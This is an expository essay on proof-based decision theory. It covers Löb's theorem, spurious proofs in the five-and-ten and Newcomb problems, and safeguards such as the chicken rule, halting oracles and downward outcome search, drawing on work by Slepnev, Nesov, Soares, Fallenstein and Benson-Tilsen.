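By Löb's theorem, the system can prove □S → S only for sentences S that it proves anyway, even though □S → S claims only that a proof of S can be trusted. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's result on consistency is a special case. Let S be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Then "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 has no proof", which asserts that the system is consistent. If the system proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1.

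The usual proof of the theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that the system proves □S → S.

1. By Gödel's methods, one can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then S".
2. Suppose that L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it also proves that L has one. By the definition of L, it then proves S. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □S.
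3. Combined with the assumption □S → S, this gives □L → S.
4. But □L → S is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
5. The system can verify this proof, which gives □L. With step 3, it proves S.

In step 2, the system derives only what would follow if L had a proof, and that result is enough to produce a proof of S. An agent that acts on proofs can provide the assumption, since a proof that it will do something may cause it to do it.

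### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that takes $10 by default and takes $5 only if it finds a proof that $5 is better:

```
U():
    if A() = 10:  return 10
    if A() = 5:   return 5

A():
    search for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
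        with x and y taken from 0, 5 and 10, and x greater than y
    if the search finds one:  return 5
    else:                     return 10
```

Demski and Garrabrant show that the agent finds such a proof and takes the $5 if it searches for long enough, even though the proof seems impossible because taking $10 yields 10. Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

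1. Suppose that S has a proof and that the search reaches it.
2. S has the required form, with x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent returns 5.
3. Then U() = 5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half is true as well, because its "if" clause, A() = 10, is false.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. Steps 1 to 3 use nothing but the code of A() and U(), so the system can go through them and prove □S → S.
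5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The limit on the agent's search matters only if it is too small to allow the proof in step 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Each step is valid and S is true, but the part about the $10 holds only because the agent won't take the $10. The agent won't find an error in the proof by thinking longer, and it won't learn from experience because it never takes the $10.

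*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the puzzle to a simpler case. Suppose an agent can drink a coffee worth 1 or do something disastrous worth −100, and its whole program is "if I can prove that I will do the disastrous thing, do it, and otherwise drink the coffee". A proof that it will do the disastrous thing would make it do so, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The program is clearly not sensible, since a proof that one will do something isn't a reason to do it. The agent facing the two bills in effect has the same program. Because U() returns 10 whenever A() = 10, the claim that taking $10 yields 0 can be true only if A() is not 10. Proving S therefore amounts to proving that the agent will take the $5.

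A person who is certain to take the $10 may also have strange beliefs about the alternative. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who thinks "I'd have to be blind" to take the $5. This absurd belief does no harm because it is about the worse option. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the better option, and it keeps the agent from choosing that option and seeing the result.

### The proof that comes first

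Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" with this agent by making it look only for proofs in favour of $5. A proof of a consequence statement is *honest* if it derives what the world program does with the action, without relying on the fact that the agent won't take it. There is a short, honest proof that $5 yields 5 and $10 yields 10, but the agent ignores it because x is smaller than y in that proof.

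If the agent instead accepts a proof of any sentence of this form, whichever bill it favours, and acts on the first one it finds, the argument fails at step 2. Even if S has a proof, the agent might find the honest proof first and take the $10, so the system can't prove □S → S from the code unless it can also show that no other suitable proof comes earlier in the search. A spurious proof does harm only if the agent finds it before the honest one.

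If the agent checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, since the honest proof requires only a brief inspection of U(). But the spurious proof can come first if U() is replaced with a program that provably returns the same values, but only after a long calculation. The honest proof becomes longer because it has to follow the calculation. The spurious proof skips the calculation and goes straight from "the agent will not take the $10" to "if it takes the $10, it gets 0", a step that is equally short however complicated the calculation is.

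### A searcher that ignores honest proofs

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs threaten UDT. Others on the forum were not sure that the worry could be made precise. Someone imagined a proof search that, like a chess program, follows promising lines and neglects others, and suggested that a suitable world might lead it to the wrong proof. Nesov doubted at first that anyone could write a proof about an agent that reads that same proof, because the more the agent reads, the longer the proof has to be.

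Slepnev found a way around this. Under his forum name cousin_it (2012), he published the construction in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The agent takes a proof as its input, and a separate program Q() supplies that proof:

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1:  return 5
    else:           return 10

A(p):
    if p is a valid proof, for some a and u, of
        "if A(Q()) = a then U() = u, and
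         if A(Q()) is not a then U() is at most u":   return a
    else:  solve the problem in some other way
```

The agent seems properly cautious because it checks the proof and ignores it if there is any mistake. It does best by returning something other than 1, which gets it 10.

Let X be the sentence "if A(Q()) = 1 then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) is not 1 then U() is at most 5". Q() searches through all proofs in order and returns the first proof of X it finds. A proof can't contain a full copy of itself, but X only has to mention the short program Q(), which avoids Nesov's difficulty about length. If X has a proof, Q() finds it, A accepts it and returns 1, and U() returns 5. Both halves of X are then true, the second vacuously, because A returned 1. This argument can be formalized in the proof system, so the system proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q() therefore finds a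 proof, and the agent takes the worse action.

Q() differs from an ordinary search only in that it skips proofs that wouldn't mislead the agent. Every argument it gives the agent is valid, so checking for validity won't protect the agent. Slepnev concluded that a UDT agent can't use just any source of valid mathematical arguments, since a source that selects among them can lead the agent to an arbitrary action. This conclusion is also relevant to Dai's mathematical intuition, a component that the early theory assumed only had to be accurate.

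A designer could build such a searcher by accident. Suppose the designer adds a long calculation to the last branch of U(), just before it returns 10. The honest proof that other actions are better gets longer, while the spurious proof in favour of action 1 stays about the same length because it skips that branch. If the designer has set the search to begin with actions that probably have short proofs, the agent finds the spurious proof first. In Slepnev's variant, the long branch returns 0 instead of 10. The agent may then take action 1 for the same spurious reason, but action 1 is now the best action, so a good choice is not evidence of an honest proof.

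### Is an ordinary search at risk?

After this example, readers asked whether a world could do the same to an agent with an unbiased search, one that lists proofs by length and acts on the first suitable one. One reader tried several times to write such a world program. His programs searched for proofs about the agent and adjusted the payoffs to what they found. Slepnev objected that in an early version the agent might stop at some other proof, in which case the system couldn't establish the premise of Löb's theorem. The reader himself noticed that a later version would give 5 for action 1 and nothing for any other action, whichever agent it contained. So an agent that takes action 1 in that world is right. Slepnev questioned a step in another attempt, and the discussion ended without an agreed example.

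The answer seems to depend on what the agent does once it has found a proof. The agent that Slepnev described in 2010 finishes its search and then takes the action with the largest proved utility. As shown above, if the system is sound, the agent always receives the utility in the statement that it acts on. It therefore receives at least as much as any honest proof within its maximum length gives for any action. In the five-and-ten problem, it finds the honest proof that taking the $10 yields 10. It could prefer the $5 only if it had a proof that taking the $5 yields more than 10, and a sound system has no such proof if the agent takes the $5.

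The argument from Löb's theorem also fails for this agent. To show that a proof of S would make the agent take the $5, the system would have to show that the agent's search won't find a proof of a better outcome for taking the $10. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that, so the system would have to prove its own consistency. Slepnev made the same point in 2010 about an attempted proof that two of his agents would cooperate. Agents can seldom rule out a better proof, even though they can often prove that some proof exists.

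This agent can still choose badly if the proof of what the best action actually leads to is longer than the agent's limit on proof length. It then chooses without that information, as any agent with limited time might.

An agent that acts on the first proof it finds has no such protection, and its choice depends on the order of its search. *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen about agents that search in a simple order and know that order. He gave an algorithm that predicts what these agents will do, and concluded that the only way to guarantee that they choose well is the chicken rule, which tells an agent to take any action it has proved it won't take. The worry about ordinary searches of this sort was therefore justified, even without a malicious searcher or an elaborate world.

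### Attempts to tell the two kinds of proof apart

An agent could safely act on the first honest proof it found if it could tell honest proofs from spurious ones. Checking that a proof is valid and its conclusion true doesn't help, because spurious proofs pass both tests. The agent also can't reject every proof that starts from a false supposition. If it is going to take the $5, an honest proof about the $10 also starts from a false supposition, and Peano arithmetic proves both "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The first describes what would happen if the agent took the $10, but a program can't check for that in a list of formulas.

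At a workshop on decision theory, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of "if φ then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ then not ψ", then ψ is what would really happen if φ were the case. This gives the right answer in the plain five-and-ten problem, because the proof that taking the $10 yields $10 is very short. Garrabrant deliberately kept the conjecture informal. He didn't define "much shorter", fix a formal system, or say what would "really" happen, for which nobody had a definition. People at the workshop nicknamed the conjecture the "Trolljecture". They suspected that it was false, but at first they couldn't find a counterexample.

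*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* supplied one. It concerns the following agent and world, which nobody could actually run, since the agent has to know whether a proof of any length exists:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if Peano arithmetic is consistent:  return 10
        else:                               return 0
    else:  return 5

A():
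    if Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10":  return 1
    else:                                                   return 2
```

Assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, action 1 should yield 10. But the system can prove that action 1 yields 0:

1. Add the assumption "A() = 1 and U() is not 0" to Peano arithmetic, and call the enlarged system T.
2. By the code of U(), T proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since U() would otherwise be 0.
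3. By the code of A(), T proves that the agent's search succeeded, so Peano arithmetic has a proof of "if A() = 1 then U() = 10". Peano arithmetic can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves A() = 1, and therefore U() = 10.
4. T has now shown that Peano arithmetic is consistent and that it proves the very assumption added in step 1. Adding something that a consistent system already proves can't make it inconsistent, so T proves that T is consistent.
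5. By Gödel's theorem, T must then be inconsistent. The added assumption therefore contradicts Peano arithmetic, which means that Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0".

Peano arithmetic has no proof that action 1 yields 10. If it had one, the agent would take action 1 and get 10, contrary to the result in step 5. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. According to the conjecture, it would have got 0 from action 1, and Peano arithmetic would have been inconsistent. It is very hard to believe that the consistency of arithmetic depends on which action an agent chooses.

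The example also works when both statements have proofs, as happens if the agent searches only for proofs of length up to n. The absurd statement, that action 1 yields 0, still has a short proof, whose length grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. Peano arithmetic can now also prove the intuitively correct statement, that action 1 yields 10, by tracing the agent's search step by step until it fails, concluding that A() is not 1, and using the principle of explosion. But every proof of this statement must be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise have found it and taken action 1.

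The post attributes the problem to step 3, which reasons from the agent's action back to the search that caused it. The inference is valid, but people don't reason this way about what an action would lead to. Someone who wonders what would happen if she left home an hour later doesn't conclude that her alarm clock must have failed. In a causal graph, cutting the arrows that lead into the action prevents this backward reasoning. Nobody has found an equivalent operation for proofs, which have no arrows marking one line as the cause of another.

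*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the idea by adding the facts that people want to hold fixed. It takes as premises both that A() = 1 and that Peano arithmetic is consistent. These premises contradict each other, so every statement can be proved from them, but some proofs are shorter than others. The proof that U() returns 10 follows directly from the definition of U(), while the proof that it returns 0 has to go through Gödel's theorem. The proposal scores each statement by the length of its shortest proof and that of its negation, so a statement with a short proof and a long refutation scores close to 1. This handles the counterexample correctly, but a note later added to the top of the post reports that the revised conjecture also fails, because of another counterexample from the same person. The scores were meant for someone looking at the agent from outside,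 and the post made no claim about an agent that used them to choose. *Counterfactual Induction* describes a later system that also uses proof length to assign values to statements about impossible worlds, which required generalising the notion of a probability distribution.

A different approach is to keep the agent's code out of the proofs. In the plain versions of Newcomb's problem and the five-and-ten problem, the legitimate proofs use only the code of U(), while a spurious proof has to use the code of A() to show what the agent won't do. If the system treats A() as an unknown that may take any of the permitted values, it can't derive the spurious proof. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* noted that this solves the puzzle by putting back a barrier between the agent and its world. In U2(), the predictor uses the separate program P(), and proving that P() = A() requires examining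 both programs, which a system without the code of A() can't do. Such a system would be protected from spurious proofs but would lose the ability to discover copies, which was the main attraction of proof search.

The post itself proposes that the agent reason about altered copies of itself. For each action a, the agent imagines a copy of its program that takes a immediately when it reaches the present decision. It then tries to prove which of these programs does best. Each altered program really does return its action, so the agent doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. But it has to know which parts of the world to replace with the altered program. If it replaces only the A() that collects the money in U2(), the prediction stays the same and taking both boxes comes out best. To replace P() as well, it must first recognise P() as a copy.

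Slepnev hoped in 2010 that results like his might one day make a separate theory of counterfactuals unnecessary. Attempts to separate genuine proofs from spurious ones suggest that such a theory is still needed, since each attempt relies on some prior idea of what the action would lead to. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that even the proponents of FDT admit they lack a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals. The designs that do work arrange the agent's search so that harmful spurious proofs can't arise, without labelling proofs as genuine or spurious.

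## Keeping the agent from proving what it will not do

In Newcomb's problem, the genuine statement "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000" is provable whatever the agent's code is. But the proof helps the agent only if the agent's search finds it before the agent decides. A statement with a proof found in time is *agent-provable*, a term Nesov used in the discussion of Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011).

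A designer can't prevent spurious statements from having proofs. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, notes that for an ordinary program that halts, a standard formal system can always prove what the program returns by tracing the run step by step. If A() returns 2, "A() is not 1" is therefore a theorem, and so is every spurious statement about action 1. At best, the agent acts before it reaches one of these theorems. Nesov imagines a contrived proof system that lists "if A() = 1 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000" at the beginning. The agent reads them and takes both boxes, although the genuine proof about one-boxing comes later in the list.

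### The chicken rule with a halting oracle

The chicken rule tells an agent to take any action that it has proved it won't take. Nesov had stated a version explicitly by April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." In December, Slepnev published a model that combines the rule with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any program halts. To find out whether a formal system S proves a sentence, the agent asks the oracle whether a program that searches all of S's proofs for that sentence would halt. The agent learns in one step whether a proof of any length exists, so it no longer matters which proof comes first.

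The agent works as follows:

1. If S proves "A() is not a" for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that S proves "if A() = a then U() = u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Slepnev proves that this agent takes one box in the four-line Newcomb program, using two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000" and "if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000". Both proofs need only the code of U().

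**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it also proved "if A() = 1 then U() = 42". U() can't return both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove "A() is not 1". Step 1 would then make the agent return an action S has proved it won't return. S would have proved something false, which a sound system never does. The same argument works for action 2.

Step 1 therefore finds nothing, step 2 finds 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, and step 3 returns 1.

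If S is sound, the rule in step 1 never triggers, so it never makes the agent do anything reckless. The rule still matters because S's proofs are about the agent's code, which includes the rule. Any proof in S that the agent won't take some action would make the agent take it, so a sound S has no such proof.

Slepnev first wrote that S would be inconsistent if the rule ever fired, and a reader corrected "inconsistent" to "unsound". The original wording was right for the first action the agent checks. If that action is 1 and S proved "A() is not 1", S could also prove that this proof exists and that step 1 therefore returns 1, which gives "A() = 1". For a later action, S could avoid the contradiction by proving the false statement that step 1 had already stopped at an earlier action. For example, let S be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent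 but unsound. It proves that every sentence has a proof, including "A() is not 1". By step 1 it then proves "A() = 1", and hence "A() is not 2". If the agent checks action 1 first, it finds no disproof of that action, then finds the disproof of action 2 and takes both boxes. The agent therefore needs a system that is sound, not just consistent.

Another reader asked whether S can prove Lemma 2 itself, and Slepnev confirmed that it can't. If S could, it would also prove that step 1 finds nothing and that the agent takes one box. S would then have proved "A() is not 2", so the agent would return 2. We can predict the agent's choice because we assume that S is sound, which S can't prove.

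The oracle removes two weaknesses of Slepnev's 2010 design. That agent needed a maximum proof length, which the designer had to choose and which the world program alone doesn't determine. Without the limit, its choice would have depended on the order of the proofs. With the oracle, the agent returns the action that S proves to be best, if there is one.

The agent can still discover copies of itself, because its proofs may use the code of A(). If somebody replaces U() with a scrambled program that S can prove equivalent, the agent takes one box as before. It also cooperates with an identical program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, by much the same argument.

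Step 2 fails when S can't prove what some action leads to. A reader suggested counting the utility of such an action as zero and taking another action if it has a provably positive utility. Slepnev agreed that this would work but didn't want to call the resulting agent optimal. Such worlds often arise in games between different players, and he had no good solution for those.

### A guarded search without an oracle

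The chicken rule resembles Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If such a program existed, another program could consult it about itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted. Similarly, Nesov has the agent search for proofs about its own action and contradict any prediction it finds. An agent without an oracle can search for only a limited number of steps, so the designer has to know how many are enough.

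Suppose that the agent goes through proofs in order of length, and that the honest proofs for all its actions have length at most L. The agent will have found them all by the time it has checked every proof of length L. A guard that covers the same proofs would stop the agent from disproving one of its actions in that time. But the agent might still find a short proof of a spurious statement that doesn't include "A() is not 1" as a line. Nesov therefore extends the guard:

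1. "If A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000" has a proof of length at most L.
2. Suppose that "if A() = 1 then U() = 0" also has a proof of length at most L.
3. Write one proof after the other and add a few lines saying that 0 and 1,000,000 are different numbers, so A() is not 1. The result is a proof of "A() is not 1" with length at most 2L + c, where c is a small constant.
4. If the guard covers all proofs up to length 2L + c, it finds a disproof of one of the actions, and the agent takes that action.
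5. The system has then proved something false.

So if the system is sound, the supposition in step 2 is false, and the agent finds no spurious statements among proofs of length L. Consistency is enough here, unlike in the version with the oracle, because the agent's run is finite. The system could trace that run and prove which action the agent takes, contradicting the disproof in step 4.

Nesov measures the guard in search steps, where N steps cover proofs of length L and M steps cover proofs just longer than 2L. If proofs use k different symbols, there are k^L strings of length L and k^(2L + c) strings of length 2L + c, so for a naive search M is roughly N².

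This agent is an ordinary program that returns 1 in Newcomb's problem, so the system proves "A() is not 2". But every proof of it must be longer than 2L + c, because otherwise the guard would have found it and the agent would have returned 2. The agent's choice is therefore provable, but it is not agent-provable because the proofs are too long for the agent to find.

A reader, endoself, objected that L may depend on the guard, because the guard's size is part of the agent's code and a proof that examines this code may get longer as the guard grows. Nesov agreed that this could happen, though it doesn't in his Newcomb example, where the honest proofs use only the code of U(). In general, the designer needs an L that remains an upper bound when the guard grows.

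To put this more exactly, let m be the length of proof that the guard covers, and let L(m) be the length of the honest proofs about an agent with that guard. The designer needs

m ≥ 2L(m) + c

If the honest proofs only have to contain the number m, L(m) grows about as slowly as the number of digits in m, so a large enough m satisfies the condition. If the proofs have to reproduce the guard's search line by line, L(m) may grow at least as fast as m, in which case no guard is large enough. An agent that has to recognise a copy of itself could face either case, because it might be able to prove that the two programs agree by comparing their code, or it might have no shorter method than tracing what both of them do.

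A designer who doesn't know L can make the agent look for consequence statements and disproofs at the same time. For each action, the agent checks proofs in order of length, takes the action at once if it finds a disproof, and records the first utility it finds. If the system is consistent, the agent can't find a disproof before it has recorded a utility, so it never records a utility by disproving the action and then applying the principle of explosion. But a spurious consequence statement might have a short proof of another kind, and without L the agent doesn't know how much further to search for the resulting disproof.

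Nesov's guard removes only unconditional predictions. Two copies of an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma should not be able to prove what they will do before they decide, but they need a proof that if one of them cooperates, so does the other. He suggests that an agent may control an event when it can't predict the event outright but can predict it on the assumption that the agent takes a particular action.

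### Searching from the best outcome downwards

The algorithm that Soares and Fallenstein give for proof-based UDT has no chicken rule. It uses a finite list of outcomes, sorted from best to worst, and a finite list of policies:

```
A():
    for each outcome u, from best to worst:
        for each policy a, in the order of the list:
            if Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = a then U() = u":
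                return a
    return the first policy in the list
```

The algorithm needs an oracle. Soares and Fallenstein think this is forgivable because they intend the algorithm as a definition of choosing the best policy, not as a practical method. They try it on retro blackmail, the variant of the stock-market case in which the researcher bases his forecast on a stolen copy of the agent's original code. After the theft, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can modify itself so that it would refuse to pay.

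A causal agent turns down that chance because it reasons that its modification can't affect what the researcher's copy does. If the copy would decline to modify itself, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and paying $100 million will then be better than losing $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a causal agent that is certain of this would give up $49 million to avoid being modified. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

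For the proof search they leave out the chance to modify. With utility in millions of dollars, the world program is

```
U():
    if A() = refuse:  return 0          (the forecast)
    if A() = pay:     return −100       (the agent's reply)
    else:             return −150
```

The outcomes are 0, −100 and −150, and the policies are Pay and Refuse, in that order. The agent starts with the best outcome and asks the oracle about two sentences:

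| Sentence | Has a proof? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| if A() = pay then U() = 0 | no | goes on to Refuse |
| if A() = refuse then U() = 0 | yes | returns Refuse |

The agent never reaches −100 or −150. No program could receive −150, because that would require A() to return Pay in the forecast and Refuse in the reply.

The "no" in the table needs more support than Soares and Fallenstein give it. They argue that an agent that pays is blackmailed, so the sentence has no proof. But this agent doesn't pay, so the sentence is true as a material conditional and could have a spurious proof. Soundness rules this out. If the sentence had a proof, the agent would pay at once and lose $100 million, so the system would have proved something false, namely that the agent would lose nothing.

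A spurious proof can't make this agent do worse in any other problem either. Like Slepnev's 2010 agent, it gets the utility stated in the sentence it acts on if the system is sound. By then it has already checked every better outcome and found no policy that provably leads to one.

Soares and Fallenstein make the stronger claim that Peano arithmetic can't prove "A() is not π" for any policy π. They argue that if it could, everything would follow from A() = π, including the best outcome, so the agent would return π after all. The argument is correct for Pay in the order above, but it overlooks that the agent might return another policy first. If the list begins with Refuse, the agent first asks about "if A() = refuse then U() = 0", which has a proof. Peano arithmetic can verify that proof and the code's execution, so it proves that the agent refuses and therefore doesn't pay. It also proves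 the spurious sentence "if A() = pay then U() = 0", but this does no harm because the agent has already refused and received the best outcome.

Fallenstein noticed the same exception in the discussion of *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017), where Slepnev translates this kind of agent into provability logic. Fallenstein wrote that the correct claim is that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious statements. If the system proves that the agent will not follow some policy, it also proves that this policy leads to the best outcome. The agent then acts on a proof that this policy, or one earlier in the list, leads to the best outcome, and it gets that outcome because the system is sound. Another reader remarked that it is enough to eliminate the "malignant" spurious statements.

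Demski observed that an agent that starts from the best outcome follows the chicken rule implicitly, since a proof that it won't take an action makes that action look as good as possible. Slepnev could no longer remember why the rule was once a separate step. Fallenstein explained that the 2011 agent looks for only one utility for each action. If the system proved both 0 and 1,000,000 for one-boxing, the 2011 agent might record the 0, while the agent that starts from the best outcome would find the 1,000,000 first.

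The downward search needs exact utilities and a best outcome to start from. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) proposes a version for utilities that are arbitrary real numbers, which a program can't always compare. The agent spends a fixed time looking for proofs of "if A() = a then U() is at least u", where u is a fraction, and then takes the action with the highest proved minimum. For example, if one action leads to π and every other action to 3 or less, a proof that the first yields at least 3.1 is enough. Soundness protects this agent in the same way, without an oracle or a chicken rule, because the agent receives at least the minimum it proved for the action it takes. However, the designer has to choose the time limit, and the agent may pick a slightly worse action if it runs out of time before it can separate two close utilities.

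A reader preferred to drop the time limit and have the agent prove upper and lower bounds on each action's payoff, then act as soon as the ranges no longer overlap. The post's author showed that this brings the old problem back. In Newcomb's problem, the agent might quickly prove "A() is not 1", conclude that one-boxing yields between 0 and 0, and take both boxes after correctly proving that they yield 1,000. A lower bound that is too low does no harm, because the agent can still find a higher one, but a spurious upper bound can rule out the best action. An agent that uses upper bounds therefore needs the chicken rule.

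### Which search orders are safe

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) worked out what an agent does if it has an oracle but no chicken rule. For each action, this agent goes through the possible utilities in some order and records the first one the system proves for that action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. The agent knows its own search order, its utility depends only on its action, and the system can prove what each action really leads to.

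For each action, such an agent can record only the true utility or the first utility on its list. If the system proves a false utility for an action, it also proves that the agent won't take that action. It therefore proves every utility for the action, and the agent records the first one on its list. The order of the other utilities makes no difference.

In the five-and-ten problem, let f₅ and f₁₀ be the utilities that the agent tries first for taking the $5 and the $10. Ignoring ties, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 exactly when f₁₀ is lower than both 5 and f₅.

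| First utility tried for $5 | First utility tried for $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 20 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 1 | $10 |
| 20 | 7 | $10 |

In the top row, if the system proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so it would leave the $10. The system can prove this conditional because it can derive the search order, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent won't take the $10.

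The third row would need a similar proof, but there the agent would have to record 1 for the $10 and the true utility, 5, for the $5. If the system proved that the agent won't take the $5, the agent would record 0 for the $5 and take the $10. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves that the agent won't take the $5. That theorem would be false if the agent took the $5, so the agent can't take it if the system is sound. For more than two actions, Benson-Tilsen gives a procedure that compares them in pairs and finds the agent's choice in a single pass through the list.

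A designer who knows only which actions and utilities are possible can't check these conditions in advance. Benson-Tilsen proves that the only way to guarantee that agents of this kind take the best action is to start every list with a utility at least as high as any possible utility. The designer can start each list with a symbol for infinity. The agent then records infinity for any action that the system proves the agent won't take, and takes that action, as the chicken rule demands. If there is a highest possible utility, the lists can start with that instead, as in the downward search. The chicken rule and the downward search therefore protect the agent in the same way.

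The theorem doesn't cover agents that don't know the order in which they search for proofs. The argument from Löb's theorem often fails for these agents because they can't show which proof they would find first, but it isn't guaranteed to fail.

### Objections to the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen shows that these agents need the rule but finds it unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. An agent that chooses whole policies loses even more self-knowledge. If it could prove what it will do after some future observation, it could also prove that it won't follow any policy that prescribes a different act, so it can't prove any of its future acts before it chooses. It can still prove what each policy would lead to, which is all it needs to choose.

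He also asks whether an agent that could edit its own code would delete the rule, but doesn't settle the question. The agent seems to have some reason to delete it. Its system can't prove its own soundness, so it can't prove that the rule will never fire, and if the rule did fire, the agent might have to take a terrible action. But without the rule, the agent could be misled by a spurious proof. The downward search has no separate step to delete, though the agent could still replace the whole algorithm. Benson-Tilsen adds that the rule doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. In one such framework, a rule to take any action that has probability zero may only raise that action's probability to an infinitesimal.

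*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the rule doesn't stop all spurious proofs. Imagine an agent that always pictures the number it is about to choose and no other. Suppose we prove from scans of its brain that it will picture a 5, without first proving anything about its choice. We can also prove that if it chooses 10, it will picture a 10. Supposing that it chooses 10 therefore leads to a contradiction, from which we can prove any utility. The post gives a second example in which a perfect predictor's forecast replaces the mental picture. According to the post, the rule doesn't help in either case because the proof is about something that accompanies the choice rather than the choice itself.

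This objection seems mistaken for the designs described above. If the system proves that the agent pictures only a 5, and that choosing 10 would mean picturing a 10, then in a few more lines it proves that the agent doesn't choose 10. An agent with an oracle would find that proof and choose 10. Lemma 2 and the guard that covers proofs up to length 2L + c both exclude every false utility for an action, whichever facts the proof uses. The example does work against an onlooker reasoning about someone else's agent, since the onlooker's proofs don't change what the agent does. It is harder to answer the post's more general complaint that the rule is "a hack" that avoids one particular contradiction without providing a way to construct counterfactuals.

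Soares and Fallenstein make a related point with their program that always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program never takes High or Med, so the downward search recommends whichever of those two comes first in its list. If that is High, the best action, the recommendation is right only by luck. Adding the chicken rule to the search wouldn't help, because the theorems are about the other program and stay true whatever the search returns.

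This leads Soares and Fallenstein to ask what the question "What would happen if such a program chose High?" means. They also ask how complex a program must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count. The designs that protect an agent from its own proofs don't require an answer, because they don't define counterfactuals.

### Changing the proof system or the counterfactual

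Nesov considered replacing A() with a program that S can't analyse but that a stronger system can prove equivalent to A(). This would have the effect of the chicken rule, giving S a consistent account of what each action leads to. He soon decided that this was less useful than he had hoped, because it requires finding every copy of A() in the world, which proof search was supposed to do. The chicken rule needs no such search, because it is in the agent's own code and so appears wherever the world runs that code.

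A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested using chance to keep every action possible. The agent's proofs would assume that each run of its program has a small probability p of being replaced by a program that acts at random, though this doesn't happen in reality. The agent would then compare the expected utility given each action as p approaches zero. Slepnev replied that this solves Newcomb's problem only if the run used for the forecast and the run that acts are always replaced together.

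A short calculation supports his claim. Suppose that the agent knows what its unaltered program returns, and that the random program picks each action with probability ½. If the replacements are independent, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability 1 − p/2 if the unaltered program one-boxes and p/2 if it two-boxes, whichever act the agent considers. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more, as it is for a causal theorist. If the replacements always happen together, the forecast matches the act, and one-boxing yields $1,000,000 against $1,000 for two-boxing. But then the designer again has to specify which programs are copies of each other.

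*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* develops the idea of an agent that reasons about altered copies of itself. The world program now takes an agent as input, and an operator called CounterfactuallyDoing builds a new agent that returns a chosen action in one situation and otherwise behaves like the old one. In the five-and-ten problem, this avoids the spurious proof whatever the agent's search order. The operator also works for chains of decisions, because the new agent receives a pointer to its altered self and can reason about its later choices.

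A commenter agreed that this handles the five-and-ten problem but called it "basically CDT", because the operator sets the action directly, as causal theorists do in a graph. He doubted it would work for other problems that proof-based UDT was meant to solve, such as choosing while a predictor simulates the choice. The author answered that the operator is only a way of building counterfactuals and could be used in several decision theories.

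Both can be right, depending on how the world program is written. If the Newcomb program passes its input to both the predictor and the act, the operator changes both, and one-boxing wins. If the predictor has a separate program, as in Nesov's U2(), the operator doesn't change it, and neither does the simpler method of altered copies. The charge that the proposal collapses into CDT is therefore correct for any copy that the world program doesn't already connect to its input.

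The post's author later added a case of this kind, a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. The opponent cooperates only if the agent's cooperation depends in the right way on the opponent's. The operator replaces the agent with a program that always cooperates or one that always defects, and the opponent defects against both. The agent therefore calculates a payoff of 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects. The author accepts this result, arguing that a theory should treat reliably making a choice and having committed to it beforehand as the same thing. But this opponent treats them differently, and it would have cooperated with a program whose cooperation depended in the right way on the opponent's.

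## What proof-based choice can and cannot achieve

An agent that searches for proofs from the best outcome downwards always gets the outcome it proved, if its proof system is sound. It may still do badly, because the system may have no proof of what the best action leads to. To find out when such an agent gets the best outcome available, Slepnev and others restated UDT in provability logic, where one can calculate exactly what the agent does.

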